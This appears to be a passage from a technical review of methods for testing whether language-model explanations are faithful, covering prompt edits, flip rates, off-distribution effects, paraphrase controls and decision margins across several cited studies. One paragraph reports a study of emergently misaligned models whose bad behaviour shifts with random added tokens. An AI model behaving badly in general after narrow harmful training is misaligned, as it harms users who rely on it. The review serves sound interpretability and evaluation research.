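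The size of the effects depends on the type of edit. The third-named field scores 0.322 when replaced with its opposite value, about as high as the second-named field when replaced with [UNKNOWN] (0.335). An experimenter who used one edit for some fields and another for the rest could easily rank the fields in the wrong order. Small differences between experiments also mean little, since the same opposite-value edit gave the first-named field 0.615 on one set of clients and 0.573 on another.

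Two edits can change the answer at similar average rates but have different effects for individual clients. If opposite values change the answer in 61.5 per cent of trials and [UNKNOWN] does so in 53.1 per cent, both edits could change it in as many as 53.1 per cent of matched trials or as few as 14.6 per cent. An operator investigating one recommendation needs to know whether the edits agree in that case, and cannot learn this from the averages.

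The size of an opposite-value edit also depends on the original value. Pawar and colleagues find the opposite by counting from the other end of an ordered list, so a score of $x$ on a scale from 1 to 10 becomes $11-x$. A score of 1 becomes 10, but a score of 5 becomes 6, which is no bigger than the change for a near value. In a list with an odd number of age brackets, the middle one would stay the same. A field may therefore look unimportant just because the client's value is near the middle of the scale.

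For fields that contain words, the opposite value is the valid alternative that shares the fewest words with the original, and the near value is the one that shares the most. Shared words are a rough guide to meaning, since this rule would count "never married" as close to "married". Yes-or-no fields have no near value, so the near-value edit leaves them unchanged.

In the risk task, the similar-value edit replaces a segment with another from the same category, such as one piece of profanity with another. The scores are then almost the same across the three ranks. This does not contradict the models' rankings, because those rank categories and the edit preserves the category. If the top-ranked category matters because it is present, swapping one example of it for another should have no special effect.

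These swaps changed the rating in nearly a third of trials, probably in part because segments in the same category differ in severity and even a one-point change counts as a flip. A replacement can also raise the rating, whereas deletion would usually lower it or leave it unchanged. This might explain why deleting the third-named segment had a mean score of 0.224 across all eight models, compared with 0.307 for replacing it with a similar one, though the two figures come from different sets of models. The models may also have changed some ratings just because the text changed.

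When the experimenters instead replaced the first-named segment with one from a contrasting category, its score rose to 0.706. Replacement removes one risk and adds another, so it also measures something different from deletion.

### Reactions to strange text

A model may also change its answer because the edited prompt is unlike the text it saw in training (off-distribution). *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) studied models that behave badly in general after training on a narrow set of harmful examples. The experimenters added one or a few random tokens to the end of eight test questions and collected 30 responses to each variation. The added tokens left the meaning largely unchanged but could substantially alter how badly the models behaved. Two methods based on the models' internal activations could not reliably predict these changes.

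*Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) had already reported a similar problem in image classifiers. Blacking out parts of a photograph pushed predictions towards unrelated classes and made it harder for the classifier to use the parts that were still visible. Explanations from LIME, which fits a linear model to the effects of such removals, became indistinguishable from random ones. In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) describe a classifier that correctly detected a brain tumour in a scan but changed its prediction to "healthy" when they masked irrelevant regions, although the tumour was still visible. Someone relying on a removal test would wrongly conclude that those regions were evidence of a tumour.

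An edited prompt can be strange even if every part of it is ordinary. The usual way of computing Shapley values combines some features of one record with other features of another, which creates records unlike any in the data. *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (2020) tested this method on synthetic data for which the right explanation was known. A quarter of the explanations were wrong when the data contained very little noise, and two thirds were wrong at a higher noise level. The adviser experiment has a milder version of this problem, since changing a retired client's age to 20–29 gives a valid age but a very unusual profile.

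Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) argue in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* that when an edit flips a model's prediction, the edit caused the flip, even if the edited text is unfamiliar to the model. What the model would have done if the text had been familiar is a question about a different model, with different training. They still object to using unfamiliar inputs, because people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from its data, and responses to such inputs may depend on accidents such as the random starting weights.

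They illustrate this with a classifier that learns the sentiment of single words. To measure a word's importance, the experimenter replaces it with a mask token, which never occurred in the training data. Suppose the classifier is 90 per cent confident that "dull" is negative and 90 per cent confident that "bright" is positive. If it happens to rate the mask 80 per cent negative, replacing "dull" lowers its confidence by 0.1 and replacing "bright" lowers it by 0.7. With a different random seed, it might rate the mask 80 per cent positive, and these importance scores would swap even though the classifier had learned the same thing about both words.

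### Agreement and validity

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, a paper from Guide Labs, combines two conditions in its definition of faithfulness. Agreement requires an explanation's scores to predict the effects of a stated family of edits within a tolerance. Validity requires the model's training to have included inputs edited in this way, or to have explicitly prepared the model for them.

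An attribution can meet one condition without the other. Suppose a score predicts that zeroing a sentence's embeddings will lower the output's logit (the raw score that the model converts into a probability) by 2.0, and the measured drop is 1.9. The two agree within a tolerance of 0.2, but the edit is still invalid if the training data never included zeroed embeddings. Replacing an age with a nearby one probably produces a prompt similar to those in training, but a score computed by deleting the age may not predict the result. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* criticizes gradient methods mainly on agreement, and methods that use blanks or random tokens on validity.

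Outsiders cannot check validity for models such as Claude or GPT, because the training data is not public. They can only choose edits that leave the prompt looking ordinary. A form with one missing value is presumably common enough, but Pawar and colleagues measure sufficiency by writing [UNKNOWN] in 17 of a client's 18 fields, and few real profiles look like that. Their reason for avoiding [UNKNOWN] when they measure necessity applies much more strongly here, so the sufficiency scores in the adviser task are probably less reliable than the necessity scores. They could instead fill the other fields with values from many different clients and average the results, but this would take many more runs and still create some odd combinations.

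### What the remedies cost

One remedy is to replace the missing text with something plausible. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* does this with an averaging method, which requires access to the model's probabilities and, for each prompt token, one evaluation per token in the vocabulary. For a prompt of 50 tokens and a vocabulary of 128,000, a direct calculation would take 6.4 million evaluations, and replacing whole sentences this way would be infeasible. The paper's experiments covered seven short prompts and eight models with at most 1.7 billion parameters.

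Plausible replacements may also preserve much of the meaning. In a story about a police officer examining clues, Llama-3.2-1B assigned higher probabilities to "customs" and "security" than to "police" as the first word describing the officer. The score for "police" was close to zero, which shows only that the word made little difference compared with its likely substitutes. Deleting it or replacing it with "retired" might have had a larger effect.

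A separate model can supply the replacements with fewer resources, but the result depends on both models. For this reason, *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (2026), a study of models that read images and text, excluded methods that fill gaps with generated content. It favors blocking the model's attention to a token, because even black pixels or an average embedding replace the token with another signal. Blocking attention requires access to the model's internals.

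Hase and colleagues compared five ways of removing text from the inputs to two classifiers, BERT and RoBERTa. They removed 20, 50 or 80 per cent of the tokens at random and measured accuracy, assuming that it would fall less when the altered input was less strange to the classifier. Accuracy fell least when they blocked attention to the tokens or replaced them with a mask token. Deleting the tokens gave accuracy up to 4.7 percentage points lower than blocking attention, and setting their embeddings to zero gave accuracy up to 10.5 points lower than using a mask token. Averaging over plausible replacements often gave accuracy more than 10 points lower than the best method.

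Plausible replacements may have scored poorly mainly because of the measure used. If a replacement turns "a dull film" into "a great film", the text is still natural and the classifier should change its answer, but the measure counts this as a loss of accuracy. The good result for mask tokens may not apply to current chat models, most of which were trained to predict the next token. BERT and RoBERTa were trained to fill in masked words, so the mask token was already part of their training input.

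Another remedy is to train the model on edited inputs so that they become familiar. Hase and colleagues added a copy of each training example with 50 to 95 per cent of its tokens removed and the original label kept. This lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on average across six datasets, but raised accuracy on incomplete texts by up to 22.9 points. It also nearly eliminated the differences between the removal methods they tested.

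The training also changed the measured importance of the tokens. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about passages, a random search was used to find the tokens whose removal lowered the classifier's confidence most. Confidence fell by an average of 55.8 points with ordinary training but only 31.6 with the additional examples. Part of the original fall may have been a reaction to the strangeness of text with tokens missing. But the training also rewards a classifier for giving the right answer from a few remaining words, so the new classifier may really depend less on any particular words. If so, the lower figure is accurate for the new classifier but is not a corrected estimate for the old one.

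Guide Labs trained its model Steerling-8B from the start to reconstruct text with randomly masked tokens, so the mask is a familiar sign of missing information. On standard benchmarks, the model scores within about 10 per cent of the average for open models of similar size, which used 2 to 16 times as much computation in training. This comparison does not isolate how masking affects performance, because Steerling-8B has other features meant to make it interpretable. Neither kind of training helps an operator who has to explain a decision by someone else's model.

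Sridhar and colleagues leave the model unchanged and correct its output. They take the logits $z$ for an edited input and compute

$$z'=Wz+b$$

where they choose $W$ and $b$ so that the corrected answers on edited inputs match the model's answers on the originals as well as possible. For a risk rating from 1 to 5, this means fitting just 30 numbers. They tested the correction on medical images and tables, and on medical questions that Llama-3.1-8B answered after they had replaced words with the string UNKWORDS. It often reduced the bias more than retraining did, but it needs logits, which some providers do not reveal.

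The correction can remove a general bias towards one answer, but it receives no information about which words are missing. It is fitted to recover the original answer even when decisive words have been removed, so it may also hide some real effects.

The measure of bias has a related weakness. It compares $p_k$, the share of original inputs to which the model gives answer $k$, with $q_k$, the share of edited ones:

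$$\sum_k q_k\log\frac{q_k}{p_k}$$

This measure is zero if the shares stay the same. Suppose 60 per cent of patients are healthy, and we remove all information about the patients from a perfect classifier's input. Its best prediction is then "healthy" for every patient, and the measure rises from 0 to 0.51. That rise is a sensible response to missing information and is not caused by strange text.

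Equalising the amount of retained text solves a different problem, the unfair advantage of scoring methods that keep more words. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* reports that when words in film reviews were kept in proportion to their scores, random scores kept 80 words on average and Integrated Gradients kept 18. Random scores therefore did better on the test of keeping important words, scoring 0.132 against 0.089. Once every method had to keep the same expected share of words, random scores had the lowest average on this test for both models.

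The correction takes a fair amount of computation, because the experiment repeats each test 15 times at each of 19 retention levels, or 285 times per input. The edited inputs are still unnatural, since zero embeddings replace the dropped words. Most methods beat random scores only when the inputs retained more than half of the words. The study does not establish whether the models needed more context to do the task or the methods had ranked the wrong words highest.

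### Odd prompts in ordinary use

Real users also send incomplete forms, truncated documents and garbled sentences, so experimenters have some reason to study how a model handles them. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) argues similarly that edited film reviews no real reviewer would write are still of interest, because the model will respond to them in some way and the study aims to cover all of its possible behaviour.

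This is a good reply if the edit resembles something that happens in use. If a tenth of clients leave the age field empty, the operator should know how often an empty field changes the recommendation, even if the gap itself causes the change. The edited profile should look as it would in the real system, with a blank, a missing line or the word "unknown". The flip rate helps the operator decide whether to make the field compulsory.

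An operator who wants to know whether the model treats older clients differently should change the age to other realistic values and adjust any fields that would then conflict. The reply about odd prompts does not justify leaving the age blank for this test, because the model's reaction to an empty field is not evidence of how it uses an age that is present. The reply also does not justify edits such as zeroing embeddings, which no user can make by typing a prompt.

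## Separating a component's effect from the effect of any edit

Even a realistic edit changes more than its target. Changing the patient in a prompt from male to female also changes the wording, and the model may react to the wording instead of the gender. Yang, Levy and colleagues argue in *Compared to What?* that experimenters can't attribute a changed answer to the intended factor until they know how often comparable, harmless edits also change the answer.

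### Several versions of one treatment

Epidemiologists have the same problem in medicine. VanderWeele and Hernan (2011), in *Causal inference under multiple versions of treatment*, discuss surgery at a hospital where several surgeons operate. If a patient would survive with one surgeon and die with another, "the effect of surgery" on that patient has no single value. Write $Y(a,k)$ for the outcome of treatment $a$ in version $k$, which here means surgery by surgeon $k$. To speak of one effect, we need

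$$Y(a,k)=Y(a,k')\quad\text{for all versions }k,k'$$

VanderWeele's name for this condition is treatment variation irrelevance.

Here $a$ is the value of a factor in the prompt, such as the patient's gender, $k$ is the wording that expresses it, and $Y$ is the model's answer. A case description can present a woman as "a 34-year-old female", "Mrs Jones" or just "she". If $Y$ depends on which of these wordings is used, the effect of gender on $Y$ isn't well defined.

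One solution is to study each version as a separate treatment, such as surgery by one particular surgeon. VanderWeele and Hernan point out that researchers may not know who operated on whom, but experimenters who edit prompts know exactly which text they changed. They can always make the narrow claim that replacing this text with that text changed the answer, and they need only repeated runs to support it. It is harder to justify calling the result an effect of gender.

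Another solution is to average over the versions:

$$E\left[Y(a,K(a))\right]-E\left[Y(a^*,K(a^*))\right]$$

Here $K(a)$ is the version that each case would receive under treatment $a$. A patient who must decide about surgery but cannot choose the surgeon needs to know this average, which depends on the mix of versions. Suppose swapping pronouns flips 10 per cent of a model's answers and swapping the explicit label "male" for "female" flips 4 per cent. An even mix of the two edits flips 7 per cent, but a mix with three times as many label swaps as pronoun swaps flips 5.5 per cent.

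Yang and colleagues use a form of averaging and add a comparison with paraphrases, which change the wording but keep the patient's gender. The rate at which paraphrases flip the model's output estimates how often the model reacts to wording alone. When the gender is changed, only flips in excess of that rate are evidence that gender affects the output.

### Gender swaps against paraphrases

The first test of this method used 919 diagnosis questions from MedQA, a set of multiple-choice medical exam questions. Gender was not clinically relevant in any of them. One edit swapped every gendered term in a question. For the control, GPT-5.2 reworded one randomly chosen sentence in each question, changing about the same share of tokens as the gender swap. Two models that DeepSeek had distilled from its reasoning model R1 answered the original, gender-swapped and reworded versions.

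| Model | Gender swap | Paraphrase | Excess | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 14.9% | 14.1% | about 7 questions | 0.272 |
| 70 billion parameters | 7.4% | 6.0% | about 13 questions | 0.038 |

The evidence of a gender effect is better for the larger model than for the smaller one, although the effect is small. Paraphrases flipped the smaller model's answers almost as often as gender swaps did, and the difference could easily be chance. Without this control, the smaller model would look twice as sensitive to gender as the larger one. A measure based on answer probabilities gave the same pattern.

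A control paraphrase has to change about as many tokens as the edit being tested, because larger paraphrases flip more answers. Yang and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B answer questions about 100 patients after paraphrases that changed between 5 and 60 per cent of the tokens. Over that range, the flip rate rose from 6 to 14 per cent on whether the patient could manage at home, and from 5 to 13 per cent on whether the patient should visit a clinic. A gender swap that changes 3 per cent of the tokens would therefore seem to have no effect when compared with a paraphrase that changes 40 per cent, even if gender had a real effect.

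GPT-5.2 had up to 50 attempts to match each paraphrase's size to the target within half a percentage point. If none came that close, the closest attempt that did not exceed the target was used. In one patient's 58-token message, the gender swap changed one token, and so did the matching paraphrase, which turned a "somewhat intense" ache into a "fairly intense" one.

### MedPerturb with a control added

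Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *The MedPerturb Dataset*, reported that language models are more sensitive than clinicians to a patient's gender and style of writing. They used a model to rewrite 100 patient cases in four ways: swapping the patient's gender, removing it, adding uncertain words such as "maybe", and adding colourful words such as "wow". Four models and 36 medical students then answered three yes-or-no questions about the cases: whether the patient could manage at home, should visit a clinic, and needed tests or other resources.

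The study measured stability by mutual information, which is how much the answers to the original cases reduce uncertainty about the answers to the rewritten ones. The models scored lower than the students. But mutual information also depends on how evenly the answers divide between yes and no. A model that answers yes for 99 of 100 patients, and gives every patient the same answer after the rewriting, scores only 0.056. A student who answers yes for half of the patients and changes 20 per cent of the answers, equally in both directions, scores 0.193. The models in the study almost never recommended managing at home and almost always recommended more resources, so their low scores are weak evidence that they changed their answers more often than the students did.

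The study also had no paraphrase control. Yang and colleagues added one and tested the four edits on the three questions with two Llama 3.1 models, which have 8 and 70 billion parameters. Five measures of change gave 120 tests. Only five were significant after correction for multiple testing, all for colourful language on the smaller model. Those five cover just two of the 24 combinations of edit, question and model, because several measures describe the same answers. On the question about managing at home, colourful language flipped answers 17 percentage points more often than paraphrasing did. Neither gender edit had a significant effect in any test.

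The experiment exaggerates the effect of colourful language, because smaller edits flip fewer answers and GPT-5.2 could not always produce a paraphrase that changed the text as much as the colourful rewriting did. In one case the rewriting required 222 token changes and the closest paraphrase made 142. Yang and colleagues doubt that this mismatch explains the whole effect, since half of these paraphrases reached at least 97 per cent of their target. For the gender edits, 98 per cent of the paraphrases were within the tolerance.

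They also tried a simpler control, adding the sentence "A family member came with me to the appointment" before the original case. Colourful language flipped more answers about managing at home than this control did, by 26 percentage points on the smaller model and 10 on the larger one. The added sentence changes far fewer tokens than the colourful rewriting, so it is too lenient a control for that edit. The gender edits had no significant effect even compared with this control.

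To test whether rerunning the original prompts could replace the paraphrases as a control, the researchers sampled ten answers to every prompt at a temperature of 0.7 and checked whether the answers to the edited and original prompts differed by more than sampling noise. The answers differed by that much in 14 of the 24 combinations, including the gender swap on the larger model for two of the three questions. Twelve of those 14 had no significant effect relative to paraphrases, so an experimenter who controlled only for randomness would probably have reported many of them as effects of gender or style.

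The drop from 14 to two is not entirely due to the paraphrases. The noise test used sampled answers, while the paraphrase tests used majority votes and token probabilities. The paraphrase tests are also stricter, because they require the edit to have a larger effect than another edit, not just some effect. Yang and colleagues do not try to determine how much each difference contributed to the drop.

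### Effects that the paraphrase test can miss

To check whether the test found so little because it was too strict, Yang and colleagues ran a positive control in which they swapped the patient's gender and asked, "Is this patient male?" The smaller model's answer flipped in 87 per cent of cases and the larger one's in 96 per cent, which was 84 and 96 percentage points more than with paraphrases. As a negative control, they asked the same question after making the patient a year older. Just one of the ten tests on the two models was significant, and barely so (p = 0.046).

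These checks show that the method detects an enormous effect and seldom finds one where there should be none, but not that 100 cases are enough to detect a small effect. In another experiment, Qwen3-32B read 4,472 biographies and decided whether each described a professor or a nurse. Swapping the gender flipped only 0.7 percentage points more answers than paraphrasing did, a clearly significant difference. On MedQA, the smaller model's excess was slightly larger, at 0.8 points, but it was not significant with 919 questions.

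A paraphrase may also change the meaning. In a medical case, a slightly different word can shift the emphasis or make the patient seem less reliable, which may justify a different answer. The paraphrase flip rate then includes some answers that changed because the meaning did, so it is too high a baseline for the targeted edit. Yang and colleagues therefore call their tests conservative and take a null result to mean that an edit's effect is indistinguishable from that of paraphrasing, not that the edit has no effect.

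Comparing only the sizes of the changes, and not their directions, can also miss an effect. Suppose that changing a person's race raises the log-odds of a yes by 1 in every prompt, while paraphrases raise them by 1 in half of the prompts and lower them by 1 in the others. A comparison of sizes would show no difference, even though the average change is 1 for race and 0 for the paraphrases.

This matters for the reanalysis of DiscrimEval, a set of 70 scenarios in which a model makes decisions about people of different ages, races and genders. Changing a white person to a Black one raised the larger Llama model's log-odds of answering yes by 1.00 on average, enough to raise a 50 per cent probability of yes to 73 per cent. But none of the 14 demographic changes had a significantly larger effect than paraphrasing. All the tests ignored the direction of the effect, so they don't show whether the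 models systematically favoured some groups.

A test of direction also needs a paraphrase control, because the effects of paraphrases do not always cancel out. On Q-Pain, a set of cases about pain treatment, Yang and colleagues measured how GPT-2 Large's average probability of refusing treatment changed. After correction for multiple testing, five of 28 comparisons between demographic groups were significant, but so were 18 of 28 comparisons between original cases and their paraphrases. In the experiment with biographies, where they did compare directions, they found a clear bias, with a change from a man to a woman lowering the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5.

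### Harmless edits differ from one another

The choice of control would matter less if all harmless edits had similar effects. In *Fragile Reasoning*, Han, Rizk and Santosh (2026) tested two kinds of harmless edit on school mathematics problems. They either replaced people's names or rewrote numbers in another format, such as "$5" as "5 dollars". They counted a flip when a model answered the original problem correctly but the edited version incorrectly.

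| Model | New names | New number format |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 27.3% | 63.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 23.5% | 43.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 18.2% | 39.6% |

Reformatting numbers flipped about twice as many answers as changing names, though neither edit changes the correct answer. If an experimenter changed a price and used a name change as the control, much of the price's apparent effect might come from the model's sensitivity to how numbers look. A better control would rewrite the same price in another format.

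Adding a single irrelevant word can also lower a model's accuracy. Shimgekar, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt PerturbAItions*, appended one word to each of 900 questions and limited the models to one-token answers. Random words such as "banana" reduced GPT-5-nano's accuracy from 64.7 to 60.3 per cent and Gemini-2.5-Flash's from 59.1 to 45.9 per cent. With polite words such as "please", Gemini's accuracy was 59.9 per cent. When the models could answer freely, the effects were smaller and mostly not significant. The control should therefore use the same answer format as the main test.

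With so much variation, an experimenter could make almost any component look important or unimportant through the choice of control. Choosing several control edits before seeing the results is safer.

### Supplying a fact that the model says is missing

Two edits that change the same amount of text can still differ in where they change it. In the MedQA experiment, the gender terms could be anywhere in the text, while the paraphrase changed one random sentence. In *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, Rastogi (2026) separates the content of an edit from its location.

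The experiment tests a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate. The model receives a question and short profiles of several candidates, chooses one, and names another it rejected and what that candidate's profile lacks. In one example, the question was which of two films had a director who died later. Llama-3.1-8B chose *Nootrukku Nooru*, and its stated reason for rejecting *The Hole in the Wall* was that the profile did not mention the director's death. If that reason affected the choice, adding a sentence about the director's death should make the model more likely to choose *The Hole in the Wall*. The added sentence does not have to be true, because the stated reason was only that the information was missing.

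Rastogi asked the question again after each of four edits:

| | At the rejected candidate | At a candidate the model had not mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence with the missing fact | Edit 1 | Edit 3 |
| Irrelevant sentence of similar length | Edit 2 | Edit 4 |

Comparing the rows shows the effect of changing the content at a fixed location, and comparing the columns shows the effect of moving the same sentence. In the example, only Edit 1 changed the answer. The model chose *The Hole in the Wall* and cited the new sentence as its reason. With the irrelevant sentence, it kept its original choice and repeated its complaint.

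A fifth condition reran the original prompt unchanged. The models always generated the most probable next token, and none of the 1,264 reruns changed the answer, so random variation cannot explain any of the results.

The main measure is how often the model switches to the candidate whose profile was edited. When the rejected candidate's profile was edited, adding the fact described as missing in the model's output caused a switch in 25 items where adding the irrelevant sentence did not, and the reverse happened in seven. The odds ratio is $25/7=3.57$, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.54 to 8.26. The two edits had the same result in roughly 350 of about 380 usable items, so the missing fact made a difference, but only in a small minority of cases.

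The table shows the odds ratios for all three parts of the experiment. An asterisk marks those that remained significant after correcting for all twelve comparisons.

| Comparison | Three models, four candidates | Three other models, four candidates | First three models, six candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing fact against irrelevant sentence, at the rejected candidate | 3.57* | 1.67 | 2.13 |
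| Missing fact against irrelevant sentence, at the unmentioned candidate | 2.83 | 3.25 | 4.40* |
| Rejected against unmentioned candidate, with the missing fact | 1.89 | 0.83 | 2.04* |
| Rejected against unmentioned candidate, with the irrelevant sentence | 2.11 | 1.22 | 4.00* |

The content effect at the rejected candidate did not replicate on the second set of models, where the counts were ten and six. This is weak evidence against the effect, because so few answers changed that the experiment could not reliably distinguish an odds ratio of 1.67 from one of 3.57. All six odds ratios for content are above 1, which suggests that the missing fact has some influence. But the odds ratio of 4.40 is no longer significant when Mistral-7B is excluded.

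The sentences also differed in more than the missing fact. The irrelevant ones came from other articles and read less naturally after their subjects were replaced. Among the third of items whose two sentences were closest in fluency, the odds ratio at the rejected candidate fell from 3.57 to 2.00 and was not significant. Rastogi concludes that the experiment bounds the content effect but does not establish it.

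An inserted date might also make the edited candidate the right answer, which would give the model a legitimate reason to switch. This probably does not explain the main result, because the odds ratio was higher for items where an inserted date could not have this effect (5.33) than for the others (2.25).

In the experiment's clearest result, the effect of an irrelevant sentence depended on where it was placed, not on what it said. With six candidates, the same sentence caused a switch only when placed at the rejected candidate in 36 items, and only when placed at the unmentioned one in nine, an odds ratio of 4.00. The result was still significant when any one model was removed.

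The location effect may arise because the rejected candidate is usually the runner-up. Its average probability before any edit was 0.140, compared with 0.060 for the unmentioned candidate, so a smaller change may be enough to make it the answer. Rastogi tested this on items where the two probabilities were within a factor of three of each other. The effect remained, with counts of eight and one, but nearly all of these items came from Llama. With a stricter limit on the difference, the counts were four and zero, which is too few to settle the question.

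The component a model ranks highest may be one where almost any edit would change the answer. If experimenters edit only that component, they may mistake its sensitivity to any edit for evidence that the model's reason was correct.

### Four controls for a ranked component

Suppose a ranking puts a client's age first, and changing "60–69" to "20–29" often changes the adviser the model recommends. An experimenter can test four other explanations before concluding that the client's age caused the change.

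| Control | Example | Rival explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited rerun | The same profile again | The model's answers vary from run to run |
| Length-matched paraphrase | "Age: 60 to 69" | The model reacts to new wording |
| Irrelevant edit at the same place | "Age: 60–69 (see form)" | The model reacts to any new text at this place |
| Same kind of edit at a lower-ranked component | The opposite communication preference | Edits of this kind change the answer wherever they are |

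If the real edit flips the output clearly more often than a control does, the rival explanation in that control's row cannot account for the whole effect.

A paraphrase keeps the information in a field the same, so it does not control for the new information that the real edit introduces. Adding an irrelevant remark to the field shows whether new information there is enough to change the answer. An irrelevant remark is also useful when a component is too short to paraphrase. An experimenter may then have to reword another part of the prompt, as Yang and colleagues did when they changed "somewhat" to "fairly", and the paraphrase no longer controls for location.

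The unedited rerun, the paraphrase and the irrelevant edit can together show that age has an effect, but to show that age should rank above the other fields, the experimenter also has to edit a lower-ranked one. Rastogi could put an identical sentence in either profile, but reversing an age and reversing a communication preference are different edits, and one may be much more drastic. The lower-ranked field should therefore have its own paraphrase and irrelevant edit. Suppose that changing the age flips 60 per cent of answers and an irrelevant edit to the same line flips 35 per cent, while changing the communication preference flips 45 per cent and an irrelevant edit to that line flips 5 per cent. Age has the higher flip rate, but communication preference exceeds its control by more, at 40 percentage points compared with 25.

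Pawar and colleagues already have part of this control set because they edited both the named and unnamed fields. In the risk task, their swaps within a category also serve as a rough paraphrase control. When they replaced the segment named first, the rating changed about 40 percentage points more often if the replacement came from a contrasting category than if it came from the same one. That difference is better evidence that the category matters than the higher flip rate alone.

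The missing controls would not require many model calls. Changing each of the 18 fields in a client's profile three times takes 54 calls. Rerunning the original profile three times, and running a paraphrase and an irrelevant edit three times each for each of the three named fields, would add 21 calls. Running both edits for all 18 fields would raise that addition from 21 to 111.

None of the four controls accounts for unusual combinations of facts, such as a retired client in their twenties, because the paraphrase and the irrelevant remark leave the profile consistent.

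An operator investigating a single recommendation needs many paraphrases of that profile. If the new age changes the recommendation every time and none of 20 paraphrases does, wording is an unlikely explanation. Even then, the true rate at which paraphrases of that profile change the recommendation could be as high as about 14 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

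## Reading a difference between two flip rates

Suppose an experimenter edits component A in 100 prompts and flips 30 answers, then edits component B in the same prompts and flips 20. A may influence the model more than B does, but the difference may also come from the edits, the mix of prompts, the way the experimenter counts flips, or chance.

### Length, strength and decision margins

A long component gives an edit more text to change, and larger edits flip more answers even when they are harmless. But dividing each flip rate by the number of edited words would overcorrect. *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (Yu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 3,360 French questions after leaving out apostrophes, removing accents or adding typing errors. Each question had a mild version and a strong one, which kept all the mild edits and had about twice as many edited words in total. Doubling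 the edits raised the flip rate by only 39 to 58 per cent. This is roughly the increase one would expect if each edited word pushed the model towards or away from its answer at random. Such pushes partly cancel, so their typical total grows with the square root of their number, which means it rises by about 41 per cent when the number doubles.

The number of changed tokens is also only a rough guide to an edit's strength. In *perturber* (2026), which presents a tool for making small edits, swapping a word for one easily confused with it flipped an answer without changing the token count.

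Decision margins matter because the same push flips more answers when more of them are close calls. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, derives a formula for this. It concerns models whose probabilities have shifted slightly through compression, but the reasoning also applies to prompt edits. Let the margin $g$ be the log of the ratio between the two highest probabilities, and let $\Delta g$ be the change an edit causes. The runner-up overtakes the original answer when $\Delta g<-g$. If the changes are small, unrelated to the margin and equally likely to go either way, then

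$$\text{flip rate}\approx\tfrac12\,\rho(0)\,E|\Delta g|$$

where $\rho(0)$ is the density of prompts with margins near zero and $E|\Delta g|$ is the average size of the change. Suppose edits to A and B both change the margin by 0.5 on average, but the density is 0.4 for the prompts that contain A and 0.2 for those that contain B. The flip rates will be about 10 and 5 per cent, although the two edits have equally large effects.

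The factor of one half appears because only changes towards the boundary can flip an answer. Edits that remove the evidence for an answer may always push towards the boundary, in which case the factor disappears. A component with such edits could have twice the flip rate of one whose edits have the same average size but push in both directions.

Yu and colleagues found that a model's correct answers were most likely to flip when their margins were small. They divided the questions that a model had originally answered correctly into four equal groups by margin. The group with the smallest margins contained 63 to 97 per cent of the flips from correct to incorrect, depending on the model and the strength of the edits. If margins made no difference, each group would contain about 25 per cent.

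When an experimenter edits A and B in the same prompts and there are only two possible answers, both edits start from the same margins, so margins cannot explain a difference in flip rates. They can explain it when A and B occur in different prompts. In the risk task of Pawar and colleagues, for example, each prompt contains only three or four of the eight risk categories. If the model happens to give the highest rating a much higher probability than any other in prompts with jailbreak attempts, jailbreak attempts will have a low flip rate whatever their effect on the probabilities. With many possible answers, the change needed to flip the output can also differ between edits to the same prompt, because the runner-up needs a smaller increase in probability to become the top answer than the candidate in tenth place does.

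### Sorting flips by the new answer

Edits to components with different functions can flip answers for different reasons. Editing a film review may change the model's judgement of the film, while editing the instruction may stop the model from giving a label. In *Are All Prompt Components Value-Neutral?*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2025) edited the components of prompts for tasks such as medical question answering and code generation. Edits to the directive, which tells the model what to do, and to additional information made more answers wrong than edits to the role or the output format.

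In the medical task, they counted an answer as broken if the output no longer contained the correct answer. A model that has lost its directive might summarise the medical text instead of answering yes or no, which would count the same as changing from yes to no. They also kept only the 20% of edited prompts whose probability under a language model fell the most relative to the original. This selection favours strange edits, so the ranking of components may partly reflect which ones are easiest to make strange.

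Editing data can cause a different problem, because the label may stay the same even when all the data is hidden. *Evaluating the Reliability of Self-Explanations in Large Language Models* (2024) reports a sentiment test in which hiding the whole review flipped the label only about half of the time. Gemma-2B labelled every hidden review "negative", so its label flipped only where it had originally been positive. In 19 per cent of cases, Llama 3-8B output a message that the review was missing. If an edit to the instruction broke the output format in 60 per cent of cases, and these counted as flips, the instruction would rank above the review, even though the review is the only evidence for the label.

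Sorting the flips by the new output helps to separate these cases.

| New output | Likely meaning |
|---|---|
| A different valid answer | The edit changed the judgement |
| The answer the model gives when it has no information | The edit removed information, and the model fell back on a default |
| The same answer in another form | The judgement did not change |
| A refusal or a request for the missing text | The model reacted to the gap |
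| No recognisable answer | The edit broke the format, or the software misread the output |

A flip rate can depend heavily on how the experimenter treats invalid outputs. Suppose that, after an instruction is edited, 60 of 100 outputs contain no valid answer and 8 of the other 40 contain a changed answer. The flip rate is 20 per cent if the experimenter excludes invalid outputs, as Pawar and colleagues do, and 68 per cent if invalid outputs count as flips. The edit demonstrably changed the answer for only 8 per cent of the prompts. Readers can calculate any of these rates if the experimenter publishes the number of invalid, changed and unchanged answers.

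Sorting flips by correctness is also useful when the correct answers are known. Under Yu and colleagues' stronger edits, Qwen3-8B changed 5.9 per cent of its answers. It went from right to wrong on 3.4 per cent of questions, from wrong to right on 1.6 per cent and from one wrong answer to another on 0.8 per cent. Accuracy fell by only 1.8 percentage points, so looking at accuracy alone would miss most of the changes. In *perturber*, swapping easily confused words barely changed any model's accuracy but changed about fifty of each model's answers.

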